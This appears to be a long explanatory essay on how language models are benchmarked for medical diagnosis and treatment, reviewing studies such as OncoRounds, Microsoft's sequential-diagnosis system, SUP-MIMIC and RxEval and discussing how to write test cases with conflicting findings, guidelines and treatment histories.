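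Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 32 models, at 68.1% overall, and Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest, at 40.2%. The models averaged 66.6% for diagnosis, 58.8% for treatment and 43.6% for the differential. The differential was the weakest part for every model, which supports Rao and colleagues' finding with a different scoring method. Newer models tended to score higher, so those released since may do better.

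The models made fewer requests in each round, averaging 7.5 in the first, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. The second round also had fewer results to request, so the share of available information they obtained stayed at 57%, but in the third round it fell to 26%. Several models requested only one or two items in that round before answering, and never received the genetic results on which the choice of treatment depended.

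Models that obtained more of the available information also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge. The correlation can't establish this, because a model that knows more medicine will also know what to request. Giving each model the complete file would test the conclusion directly. If a model's score then rose to near 100%, the problem was its failure to request information, but if the score barely changed, the problem was its knowledge or reasoning.

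The share of information obtained is also an imperfect measure of how well a model asks, because it counts every item equally. In the invented case, the crackles add nothing once the film is available, so a model that skipped them would have a lower share but lose nothing useful. The genetic results, however, can change the treatment. A better measure would count only the requests that could alter a decision.

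Part of the shortfall may come from the interface. About 17% of requests were invalid, and another 15% were for results not yet available in that round. The benchmark also ended a case after too many wrong requests. A model that has had several requests refused might reasonably ask for less.

### Do early errors persist?

Braitsch and colleagues compared the first-round and last-round diagnoses for 630 model-case pairs. In 323 pairs, the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and in 212 of these (65.6%), the last diagnosis was still not fully right. They attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to hold on to a first impression.

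The comparison with correct first diagnoses makes the evidence weaker than it sounds. Of the 307 pairs that started with the right diagnosis, only 151 (49.2%) were fully right at the end. Starting wrong therefore lowered the chance of finishing right from 49% to 34%. Hard cases and weak models would produce some of that gap even if no model held on to its first idea. (The paper says that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of right ones, but 65.6% is only a third more than 49.2%.)

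The answer key also became stricter. Naming the general disease could be enough in the first round, but the last round required its exact genetic subtype and risk group. In one case, models correctly diagnosed a bone marrow disorder in the first round and recognised in the last that it had become leukaemia, but lost credit for an incomplete classification. Of the 29 correct first diagnoses in that case, 26 were graded less than correct by the last round. These models had updated their diagnosis but left out details, so this was not anchoring. Across all cases, the share of completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% to 11.6%.

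Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of its eight early errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. Language models may therefore not inevitably persist in early errors, though these numbers are small.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed most of these failures, because a model can reason well from the results it has and still fail to request one it needs. Braitsch and colleagues graded 1,008 reasoning records from 17 models, and 91% met a standard for good clinical reasoning. Reviewers marked an error in only 8.8%.

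### Microsoft's sequential-diagnosis system

The most favourable results for models that request information come from Microsoft. Reuters reported in October that the company's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). The study was published in *Science*. An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the method in detail.

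Nori and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a simulation. A doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. It would supply a chest X-ray if asked for one, but refuse a vague request for "imaging". It reports test results without interpreting them.

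Players often request tests that the original patient never had. At first the Gatekeeper returned "Not Available", but this revealed that the request did not lead toward the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a plausible result. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possible problems, and decided that none had given the diagnosis away.

Another kind of leak is harder to catch this way. The Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so the results it makes up may fit that diagnosis more neatly than real ones would. In the invented case, 28% of pneumonia patients with a shadow have no crackles. If the Gatekeeper always reported crackles, each answer would be reasonable, but the case would be too easy. Drawing the missing results from a table of probabilities avoids this problem.

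The simulation also adds up costs, which discourages a player from ordering every test. Each visit costs $300, however many questions it includes, and test prices come from a large US health system. The table gives the results from the 2025 version. OpenAI's o3 appears both alone and inside Microsoft's system.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
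| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in Microsoft's system, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in Microsoft's system, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several runs of the system combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's system has one model play five roles. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses tests that would distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth watches the costs, and the fifth checks the output for mistakes. With o3, this mostly saved money. Without a budget limit, accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy rose more with weaker models.

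One case shows how a question can replace expensive tests. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected that an antibiotic was poisoning him, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The five-role version asked whether he had swallowed any sanitiser, confirmed it with a blood test, and got the diagnosis right for $795.

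Newer models can make a similar mistake. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells a case from the *Science* version about a patient with weak legs, bleeding gums and loose teeth. On its own, GPT-5 focused on nerve disease and missed the diagnosis. Within Microsoft's system, the model linked the bleeding gums to earlier stomach surgery and a diet low in fruit, tested for vitamin C and found scurvy.

### The restrictions on the physicians

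The 21 physicians had a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources, partly because a search could have found the published case. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, and the best of them got 41% right.

These conditions are harsh because the journal selects its cases for difficulty, and a generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist or at least look something up. The *Science* version relaxed the restriction on references. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, against 83% for the system. Access to references therefore explains some of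 the original gap, but not most of it. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Neither version tested specialists or teams, so the results don't show that the system beats the care that patients with difficult cases would actually receive.

### Why both results can hold

OncoRounds found that models are poor at seeking information, while Microsoft found that they far outperform doctors at a task that depends on it. Both findings can be true because the studies used different standards. OncoRounds compared models with a perfect score and reported no results for doctors. Microsoft compared them with generalists working outside their usual field. A model that scores 68% falls well short of perfect, but it might still beat a family doctor by a wide margin on the same blood-cancer cases.

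The rules for a correct answer also differ. Microsoft's simulation accepts a diagnosis that lacks a minor detail if the patient's care would stay largely the same. OncoRounds gives only partial credit for the right disease without its subtype. It also scores the differential and the treatment, and both lowered the overall results.

In OncoRounds, the share of available information that models obtained held steady until the last round, then fell sharply. By that round, the model had already made two diagnoses and needed further results to refine the classification and choose a treatment. Microsoft's simulation ends as soon as the model commits to a diagnosis, so it can't detect that failure.

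In OncoRounds the models requested too little, but in Microsoft's simulation o3 on its own spent too much, more than twice as much as the physicians. The instructions may explain some of this difference. Microsoft's basic prompt told models to ask enough questions and order enough tests, and let them order several at once. OncoRounds allowed one item per turn and cut off models that made too many wrong requests. How much a model asks for therefore depends partly on the test's instructions and limits, and testers should vary these before treating the result as a property of the model.

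Microsoft's NEJM cases also included no patients who were healthy or had a minor illness that would pass, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

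## Writing cases whose findings conflict

A model that requests more tests will sometimes get results that disagree. Suppose the 68-year-old with the shadow on the X-ray also has low procalcitonin, a blood protein that usually rises in bacterial infections. The shadow suggests pneumonia, but the blood test suggests heart failure. If both findings are accurate, the model should weigh one against the other. If the blood may have come from another patient, the model should recommend repeating the test. Guidelines can also disagree. For example, French and American doctors may recommend different scans for the same patient, in which case the model should name the guideline it is following. A test writer must decide which of these problems a case poses before setting the answer key.

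### Weighing two accurate findings

If, among patients with a shadow, a low procalcitonin is 0.3 times as common in pneumonia as in heart failure (an invented figure), Bayes' rule lowers the odds of pneumonia from 3.3:1 to 1:1 and its probability from 77% to 50%. An item scored on the single most likely diagnosis then has a poor answer key, because either answer will be wrong for half of such patients. Small disagreements about the ratio also change the key, since heart failure is more likely (60%) at a ratio of 0.2 and pneumonia is more likely (60%) at 0.45.

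The same vignette can have a good answer key if the question is whether to treat for pneumonia. Under the earlier penalties (4 points for untreated pneumonia, 1 for unnecessary treatment), the expected penalty is 0.5 points for treating and 2 for not treating. Treating remains better unless the blood test's likelihood ratio is below 0.075, so experts can disagree about the test and still agree on the answer. A real item would also have to rule out viral pneumonia, which often leaves procalcitonin low and doesn't respond to antibiotics. If the writer wants to ask for a diagnosis instead, a weaker conflicting finding would help, because a likelihood ratio of 0.8 leaves the probability of pneumonia at 73%.

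When the probability of a diagnosis is 50%, the best response is that the evidence doesn't settle it. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise such cases. They took hospital notes that met the official criteria for a disease and masked some of the evidence in half of them. The model had to name the disease and flag the diagnosis as uncertain if the note no longer met the criteria.

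The best of four open models flagged only 5.7% of the masked notes. Its F1 score, which also counts false alarms, implies that it flagged about the same share of the complete notes, so it could not tell the two apart. Zhou and colleagues then trained the models on about 17,000 notes and called the trained versions ConfiDx. The best version flagged 66% of the masked notes and, by the same calculation, about 20% of the complete ones.

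Five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, judged a set of 20 published case reports with the diagnosis and its criteria in the prompt. They were right 45% to 65% of the time, where a coin toss would average 50%. ConfiDx scored 80% to 90%. Doctors who used ConfiDx recognised uncertainty 10.7% better than doctors working alone. ConfiDx had learned the study's definition of uncertainty from thousands of labelled notes, which may explain part of its advantage. The masked notes also contain missing findings rather than conflicting ones, and a model that has learned to notice a missing test might not flag a case in which every test is present but two results conflict.

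### Scoring contrasting pairs

Paired items can expose a model that favours one answer. For example, two versions of the 68-year-old's case, both without the blood test, can differ only in whether the film shows a shadow. The model is asked whether each man probably has pneumonia. The probability is 77% with the shadow and 23% without it, so the correct answers are yes and no. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gets both items right. A model that always answers "no" gets one item right in every such pair, so it scores 50% on individual items but 0% pairwise. Random guessing scores 50% on individual items and 25% pairwise, on average.

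Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SUP-MIMIC*, searched real intensive-care records for pairs like this. For each of 200 diseases, they used a standard machine-learning method to find the 20 measurements that best separated patients with the disease from patients without it. The distance between two patients is their average difference on those measurements, with each one scaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers then collected two types of pair:

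- A divergence pair has one patient with the disease and one without it, who are closer together than three-quarters of the pairs in which both patients have the disease.
- A convergence pair has two patients with the disease who are further apart than three-quarters of such pairs.

The test cases are the closest divergence pairs and the most distant convergence pairs. The model receives one patient at a time, with all 448 measurements from the first 24 hours of intensive care. The prompt asks whether the patient has the disease, requires a yes or no answer, and forbids the word "uncertain", so a model gets no credit for identifying balanced evidence.

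The 13 models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and nine open models, two of them with medical training. On divergence pairs, GPT-4o was right on 68% of individual patients but got 37% of pairs fully right, which was still the highest share of any model. On convergence pairs, its figures were 52% and 30%. No model got more than 40% of either type of pair fully right.

Yu and colleagues see the fall as a sign of fragile reasoning. If GPT-4o's two scores on divergence pairs cover the same answers, it got exactly one patient right in 62% of the pairs, which means it gave both patients the same answer. It may have missed a decisive finding, but a perfect reader could also answer this way. In the invented case, if a tester pairs a man with pneumonia and a man with heart failure, both with a shadow, and shows only the films, the perfect reader will say "pneumonia" both times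 and score 0% pairwise.

The search in *SUP-MIMIC* favours pairs of this kind, because it keeps patients with different diagnoses whose most informative measurements are nearly the same. The other 428 measurements may distinguish the patients in some pairs, but the study doesn't establish how many. Three physicians on the team judged that the measurements were enough for a reliable diagnosis. The paper reports how well the physicians agreed, but not how many pairs they got right. Without that figure, we can't tell how far 0.37 falls short of what is possible.

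The labels add to the doubt because they come from billing codes. In one of the listed errors, Gemini answered that a 78-year-old with dementia and severely impaired consciousness had a sleep disorder, and was marked wrong because the answer key didn't include one. Another item is about wear in an 85-year-old's neck bones, which blood tests and vital signs can't show. Like other discharge codes, a label may also reflect a disease that appeared after the first 24 hours.

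### Why the models failed

Yu and colleagues sorted 128,904 wrong answers into four types, using the explanations that the models gave.

| Failure type | What the model did | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial neglect | Noticed separate clues but didn't combine them | 34.0% |
| Feature misweighting | Gave a finding too much or too little weight | 23.1% |
| Comorbidity conflation | Confused the disease with the patient's other long-term conditions | 22.7% |
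| Biomarker omission | Mentioned a key test result but ignored it in the decision | 20.3% |

Combinatorial neglect made up nearly half of the errors for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. This fits the idea that stronger models can interpret each test but have trouble weighing several together. The shares are uncertain, however, because the model answered "yes" in five of the seven convergence examples that the paper lists as errors. "Yes" is always correct in these examples, since both patients in a convergence pair have the disease.

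Some of the published scores are also inconsistent. On convergence pairs, Mistral-7B got 16% of individual patients right but 28% of whole pairs, which is impossible if both figures cover the same answers. The abstract reports a large drop from ordinary single-patient questions to the paired tasks, but every model had higher individual accuracy on the divergence pairs than on the ordinary questions.

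The clearest pattern is that the models tend to answer "no". GPT-4o recognised 50% of the patients who had the disease and 85% of those who didn't. This is partly due to the confidence score required for a "yes". When the researchers lowered this cut-off from 0.5 to between 0.43 and 0.48, the share of sick patients that GPT-4o recognised rose from 52% to 65%. Most of the 13 models are old, so the ranking is of little use for judging current ones. The pairwise method is still useful, as long as the writer knows which finding separates the two patients and has checked that clinicians can use that finding.

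### Evidence that arrives late

In practice, a conflicting finding may arrive after the doctor has formed an opinion. Feng and colleagues revealed cases one finding at a time and inserted evidence for a wrong diagnosis in 318 of them. They wrote a weak and a strong version of each inserted finding to measure the effect of its strength.

One case describes a man with hearing loss from a ball of fungus in his middle ear. The inserted finding is an eardrum test that suggests trapped fluid, one of the ten candidate diagnoses. A tissue sample then shows the fungus, and this finding is decisive even if the eardrum test is accurate. Feng and colleagues kept only cases in which three language models agreed that the original decisive finding still settled the diagnosis.

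When the inserted finding came early, the strong version lowered final accuracy by 1.0 to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak one across nine open models. Qwen3-8B had the smallest difference, but this doesn't show that it is robust, because its accuracy was already low. It was right in only 11% of the original cases, and it gave a diagnosis before the decisive finding in 99% of them.

Even a perfect reader would take early evidence for the wrong diagnosis seriously while waiting for more. Evidence inserted after the decisive finding makes a cleaner test, because by then it should hardly matter. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 0.3 lowers a probability of 77% to 50%, but it lowers 99% only to 97%. In the models, however, the strong version of the late evidence raised belief in the wrong diagnosis by a median of 26 points more than the weak version did, compared with 20 points when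 the evidence came early. The correct diagnosis also ended up ranked first less often, by 4 to 18 points. Some of the smaller drops could come from cases in which the "decisive" finding wasn't decisive, since human reviewers found faults in 6% of a sample from the full benchmark.

The order of the findings also affected the outcomes, although multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same odds in any order. Shuffling the findings that came before the decisive one changed 29% to 53% of the final outcomes. Part of this is general instability, because reassigning the letters A to J among the candidate diagnoses changed 10% to 29% of them. A tester should run each conflicting case in several orders and include a control that changes only the labels.

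Checking the evidence before committing to a diagnosis seems to help. Feng and colleagues built a system that gives the model reference notes on telling similar diseases apart, then calls the model again to quote the findings that support the proposed diagnosis. When cases contained strong misleading evidence, five models chose the planted diagnosis 27% to 66% of the time without the system and 6% to 16% of the time with it. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 27% to 7%.

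### A finding that may be wrong

If one of the findings is an error, weighing it carefully still gives a bad answer. Suppose the 68-year-old's notes mention that the laboratory mixed up some blood samples that morning, and there is an even chance that the low procalcitonin belongs to someone else. The result now deserves less weight, so its ratio should move towards 1. To calculate how far, say that a low result occurs in 27% of pneumonia patients, 90% of heart failure patients and 60% of the other patients whose blood might be in the tube. The new ratio is

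(0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.58

and the probability of pneumonia is 66%. A repeat test on the right patient's blood would take it to 50% if the level is low and 96% if it isn't. The correct response is to repeat the test, and the key should give no credit for a confident diagnosis without it. (Treatment need not wait for the result, since both probabilities are well above the 20% threshold.)

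If the findings conflict because a test result is wrong, the vignette must contain a clue to the error, such as a mention of a laboratory mix-up, a result dated before the patient arrived, or an implausible value. Without a clue, there is no reason to doubt the result. The writer also needs a control version without the clue, because otherwise a model that recommends repeating every test would get full marks.

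One of the model errors in *SUP-MIMIC* may be an accidental example of a case with conflicting findings. Qwen2.5-14B rejected a disorder of the adrenal glands because the patient's first potassium level was 1.0 mmol/L, and later explained away a peak of 7.9. A level of 1.0 is so low that a doctor would probably suspect a contaminated sample or a typing mistake, but the model treated it as strong evidence against the disease. The prompt limited the model to the measurements provided and gave it no way to request a repeat test.

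Few tests are built around wrong findings. *MediEval* (Qu and Färber) comes close by generating true and false medical statements in the context of real patient records, although spotting a false statement is a different task from deciding to repeat a blood test. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, 2026) gives models two documents that take opposite positions on a health question. Language models with extra biomedical training did well on this test partly because they used the correct document and resisted the incorrect one.

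### Guidelines that disagree

Two conflicting guidelines may each be valid in their own setting. For *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 vignettes about scans on which a US guideline and a non-US one give different advice. They note, for example, that US protocols for acute stroke start with a quick CT scan, while French ones favour an early MRI.

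When the prompt named no guideline, DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o3 and the French model Mistral Large each followed the US guideline in 27 of the 30 cases. With the vignettes in French, they did so in 24 to 26. Bazerbachi and colleagues call this a bias, and it would cause trouble in a French hospital. But an English vignette that doesn't say where the patient is has no single right answer, so its answer key should accept either scan, as long as the response names the guideline it follows.

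Once the prompt names a guideline, the key is clear. The table shows how often the models followed it.

| | DeepSeek R1 | o3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guideline named | 87% | 77% | 80% |
| Non-US guideline named | 30% | 37% | 30% |
| Non-US guideline named, with web search | 50% | 80% | 63% |
| Non-US guideline named, full text attached | 87% | 90% | 80% |

Attaching the text removed most of the gap, so the models mainly lacked the content of the non-US guidelines. They could follow a guideline when they had its text.

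Guidelines also change over time. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 195 current recommendations on diabetes and infectious diseases and wrote an incompatible "outdated" version of each, for instance by changing a blood-sugar threshold. They used a language model to turn these into 4,290 patient scenarios, half with current advice and half with outdated advice. A model tested on this benchmark, now called ConflictMedQA, should endorse the current advice and reject the outdated advice.

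GPT-4o had the best average of seven models, at 65%, but a model that endorsed everything would score 50%. It endorsed 90% of the current advice and rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice, so its pairwise accuracy must lie between 29.5% and 39.5%. Ministral-8B, by contrast, rejected 80% of the outdated advice. Its average was at most 60%, so it can't have endorsed more than 40% of the current advice. It also had the lowest rate of endorsing both versions of a recommendation, but that is easier for a model that rejects most advice.

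Most of the outdated versions were probably never real guidelines, because Wu and colleagues wrote them themselves. The results therefore show that models have trouble spotting altered advice, but not whether they remember old advice. In more than a quarter of the pairs, only the strength of the wording changed, such as from "may consider" to "should recommend", and a doctor could miss that too. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes use two sets of questions designed to detect outdated knowledge that models have memorised.

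Supplying the current text was less reliable here than in the imaging study. When Wu and colleagues added the most similar current recommendations to the prompt, Llama-3-8B endorsed both the real and the altered advice in 70% of the pairs where it endorsed at least one, up from 45%. A weak model may endorse the altered advice because it closely resembles the real advice in the prompt. Testers should therefore include altered advice even when the prompt contains the guideline.

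When a patient has two diseases with a guideline for each, naming the standard is not enough, because the guidelines may conflict. If the 68-year-old had both pneumonia with low blood pressure and heart failure, one guideline might call for intravenous fluids and the other for restricting them. Models often miss such conflicts. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 found only 8% to 18% of them, even with the relevant text retrieved. *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* describes a test of nine models on 76 invented patients whose guidelines conflict by design. Judged against a checklist for each patient, the models' drafts most needed a dietitian's review where they had to resolve the conflict. A similar checklist for the 68-year-old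 would give one point for noticing that the guidelines conflict about fluids and another for a safe plan, such as giving a small amount of fluid and then examining him again.

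## Making the right treatment depend on earlier treatment

The best treatment for a patient depends partly on what doctors have already tried. If the 68-year-old with pneumonia has just finished a full course of amoxicillin and is no better, prescribing it again is probably a mistake, even though it was the right drug a week earlier.

Earlier treatment can change the next step in at least six ways.

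| What happened before | Example | Effect on the next step |
|---|---|---|
| A drug failed | Pneumonia is no better after a full course of amoxicillin | Question the diagnosis and the drug |
| A drug partly worked | Depression has lifted somewhat on an antidepressant | Raise the dose or add a treatment instead of starting again |
| Intolerance or allergy | Penicillin caused a rash | Choose a drug from another family |
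| Interaction with a current drug | The patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner | Avoid clarithromycin, which can raise the risk of bleeding, or monitor closely |
| Cumulative dose | The patient has had a lot of doxorubicin, a cancer drug that can damage the heart | Switch before the lifetime limit |
| An altered test result | Antibiotics came before the blood culture | Don't treat a negative culture as proof that there is no infection |

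An allergy, a drug interaction or a cumulative dose limits the choice of drugs whatever the diagnosis. A failed drug can also change the diagnosis, so cases with a failed drug require more reasoning.

Later treatments also fail more often. In *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Individualized Treatment for Depressive Disorder*, which covered 715,246 patients, the first antidepressant treatment failed 26.6% of the time and later ones 54.3%. A test with only first visits leaves out these harder decisions.

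### Three versions of the pneumonia case

In the simplest history-based pair, the man is untreated in one version and has taken amoxicillin without improving in the other. Both versions end with the same question, "What should the doctor do next?", and the same options. The untreated version should say that he has taken no antibiotics, so that both versions have a sentence about treatment in the same place.

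The answer keys need a current guideline. NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, replaced its older pneumonia guidelines in September 2025. On the severity score that NICE recommends for hospitals, the man gets one point for his age. If nothing else adds a point, his pneumonia usually counts as low-severity, and the first choice is amoxicillin, 500 mg three times a day for five days. The vignette therefore has to give his breathing rate, blood pressure, blood urea and mental state, and say that he isn't allergic to penicillin. (General practitioners use a slightly different score, on which one point usually means moderate severity. NICE's *Community-acquired pneumonia (adults presenting to primary care)* still puts amoxicillin first, with a second antibiotic if the doctor suspects certain less common bacteria.)

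For a patient who hasn't improved as expected, NICE recommends reassessing them, referring them to hospital, sending a sputum or similar sample if nobody has sent one, and considering non-bacterial causes such as influenza. It doesn't name a replacement for amoxicillin in this situation, so an answer key that accepted only doxycycline, for example, would go beyond the guideline.

The writer must also leave no doubt that the earlier treatment failed. According to NICE, most adults can expect their fever to be gone within a week, but a cough may take six weeks to improve substantially. A patient described as "still coughing after a week" may therefore be recovering normally. A better sentence is "He took all 15 doses, but his fever and breathlessness have not improved."

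In a third version, the man took only four of the 15 doses. This is realistic, since *Cavitary Pneumonia* cites estimates that 39% to 51% of patients don't take antibiotics as prescribed. It also describes a patient whose ordinary pneumonia left a lasting cavity in the lung after repeated missed doses. A patient can thus get sicker because of missed doses, which doesn't show that the bacteria resist the drug.

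| Version | Best next step | Is repeating amoxicillin reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Start amoxicillin | Does not apply |
| All 15 doses, no improvement | Reassess, send a sample, look for other causes | No |
| Four of 15 doses, no improvement | Reassess, send a sample, ask why he missed doses | Yes, if he is stable and can take it properly |

The last two versions have mostly the same answer key, because a man who is still ill needs reassessment in both. Asking only about the next step would barely distinguish them, so the writer should also ask about repeating amoxicillin. NICE's recommendations on reassessment don't mention missed doses, so clinicians would have to agree on that part of the key.

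The number of doses matters because it changes how much a failure to improve lowers the probability of pneumonia. With a shadow on the film, that probability was 77%, and heart failure was the alternative. Suppose that after a full course of amoxicillin, 20% of pneumonia patients and 90% of heart failure patients are no better (invented figures). The likelihood ratio is then 0.22, and by Bayes' rule the probability of pneumonia falls to 43%, which makes heart failure the more likely diagnosis. After only four doses, perhaps 70% of pneumonia patients would be no better, and still 90% of heart failure patients. The ratio would then be 0.78, and the probability of pneumonia would fall only to 72%.

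Data from real patients support reconsidering the diagnosis when treatment fails. *Application value of metagenomic next-generation sequencing based on protective bronchoalveolar lavage* followed 274 patients whose pneumonia had not responded to initial treatment. In 55%, the first drugs didn't cover the germ responsible, and 31% had a non-infectious lung disease, such as a tumour. Another 7% recovered on the same drugs given for longer, so repeating a treatment is occasionally right even after it seems to have failed.

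Earlier treatment can change the correct answer under one guideline but not another. The review *Pneumonia* describes US guidance that outpatients who have taken antibiotics in the past three months should get a stronger combination, apparently even if the earlier course worked. NICE only asks doctors to take recent antibiotic use into account. A test case about a patient who recently took antibiotics should therefore name the guideline to follow.

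### Vignettes that list past drugs

Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models*, tested how well GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, chose the next drug for patients who had already taken others. They wrote 50 vignettes that listed each patient's current and past medications, and three experts ranked the five best and five worst next drugs for each. The researchers ran each vignette through the model 20 times, varying the patient's race and gender.

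When the prompt included an excerpt from a treatment guideline, the model's first choice matched the experts' in 50.8% of cases, compared with 23.4% without the excerpt. A group of 27 community clinicians averaged 23.1%. But the excerpt did not reduce bad advice. The model's five suggestions included at least one drug that an expert considered poor or contraindicated in 12.0% of cases with the excerpt and 10.8% without it. Perlis and colleagues nevertheless write that adding knowledge to the prompt makes contraindicated recommendations less likely. They seem to base this on an earlier study of a different illness, in which a model without a guideline made such choices in 48% of vignettes.

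The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (kappa of 0.10 to 0.22), so a mismatch with their top choice is weak evidence of an error. The study doesn't show whether the model used the list of past drugs, because the researchers varied race and gender but not past treatment. They could have tested this by removing one failed drug from each list and asking the model again.

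Comparable studies of failed antibiotics are hard to find. The nearest is probably *Evaluating chain-of-thought prompting in a GPT chatbot for BCID2 interpretation and stewardship*, in which a chatbot and a hospital's antibiotic specialists interpreted a rapid test for bacteria in the blood. Evaluators rated the chatbot's tailoring of treatment to the patient as harmful or inadequate 10% of the time, compared with 1% for the specialists. The chatbot's mistakes included wrong doses for patients with kidney damage. The study did not focus on what to do after a drug had failed.

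### RxEval's real prescriptions

RxEval, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, takes its treatment histories from real hospital records. It has 1,547 questions about 584 patients. Each question starts with the patient's condition before admission, including allergies and home medicines. A timeline of drugs, laboratory results, procedures and scan reports follows and stops just before the doctors wrote a prescription. The model must select every drug they ordered at that moment. Each option gives a drug, dose and route, such as levofloxacin, 750 mg, by mouth.

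A language model first filters out moments when doctors only continued a home medicine or followed a routine. The software then creates wrong options by a method that Chen and colleagues call reasoning-chain perturbation:

1. A language model explains the real prescription as a chain of steps, each linking a fact in the record to a conclusion. In the paper's example, a scan suggests pneumonia, so the patient needs an antibiotic. The patient is allergic to penicillin, which rules out related drugs and leads to levofloxacin.
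2. Another model call checks that every fact appears in the record and that the conclusions follow. If the chain still fails after three new attempts, the software discards that moment.
3. A model alters a step, either by ignoring a fact or by changing what it implies, and prescribes a drug that fits the altered chain. Without the allergy, amoxicillin-clavulanate becomes a natural choice.
4. A final check confirms that something in the record proves the new drug wrong, and that only this patient's details rule it out. Amoxicillin-clavulanate passes. Nitrofurantoin fails, because it doesn't treat pneumonia in anyone.

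Each question gets five wrong options made this way. A model's wrong choice therefore also suggests which fact it missed, which a random wrong drug would not do.

A physician reviewed 95 of the wrong options, from 19 questions, and judged 96.8% clearly inappropriate and the other three debatable. If those three came from different questions, about one in six of the questions reviewed had a debatable wrong option. The physician did not check the options marked correct, which are whatever the doctors ordered and are an imperfect answer key.

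RxEval's sample question, an invented case that also involves a 68-year-old man with pneumonia, shows how this can matter. The answer key includes enoxaparin, a blood thinner, but a careful doctor might well leave it out. A blood test that morning shows that the man's warfarin is still working, and the timeline doesn't show an end to the heparin injections he started two days earlier.

The table shows results for some of the 16 models. Exact match is the share of questions on which the model selected all the right drugs and nothing else. Precision is the share of its selections that were right, recall is the share of the right drugs that it selected, and F1 combines the two.

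| | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% | 76.5% | 84.6% | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 79.2% | 70.3% | 71.9 |
| GPT-5 | 48.7% | 80.4% | 69.0% | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 40.0% | 74.2% | 75.3% | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o | 21.7% | 57.9% | 68.3% | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 36.7% | 71.5% | 45.2 |
| Random choice | 1.1% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 31.3 |

The paper's abstract gives 46.1% as the best exact match, but that score belongs to the model with the best F1, and GPT-5's exact match was slightly higher. All-or-nothing scoring makes the models look worse than they are, as it does on Rao and colleagues' differential questions. The questions here have seven options on average, and a model that was 90% accurate on each option would get an exact match of only about 48%. GPT-5's exact match was 69.2% on questions with one correct drug and 6.0% on questions with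 seven or more. No doctors answered the questions, so it is unclear what a good score would be.

Six of the eight proprietary models had their lowest F1 late in the hospital stay. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 75.1 early in the stay to 68.3 late, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 77.8 to 76.1 and GPT-5 barely changed. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to longer histories, since the average timeline grows from about 8 events to 31. But the late questions are also about different decisions, which may be harder for other reasons. Asking the same late question with and without the irrelevant early events would distinguish between the two explanations.

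When the researchers removed the whole timeline of events in hospital, the share of questions GPT-5 Mini got fully right (exact match) fell only from 42.7% to 33.4%. Allergies, home medicines and the original illness were evidently enough for many answers, so a good RxEval score doesn't prove that a model follows the course of treatment.

### Overlooked facts and missed conclusions

Chen and colleagues describe two types of error. In an oversight error, the model fails to use a fact stated explicitly in the record. GPT-5.4, for example, chose enoxaparin for a patient with a documented allergy to heparin, a closely related drug. In a reasoning error, the model has the facts but doesn't draw the conclusion they support. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a blood-pressure drug for a patient whose hypertension came from alcohol withdrawal.

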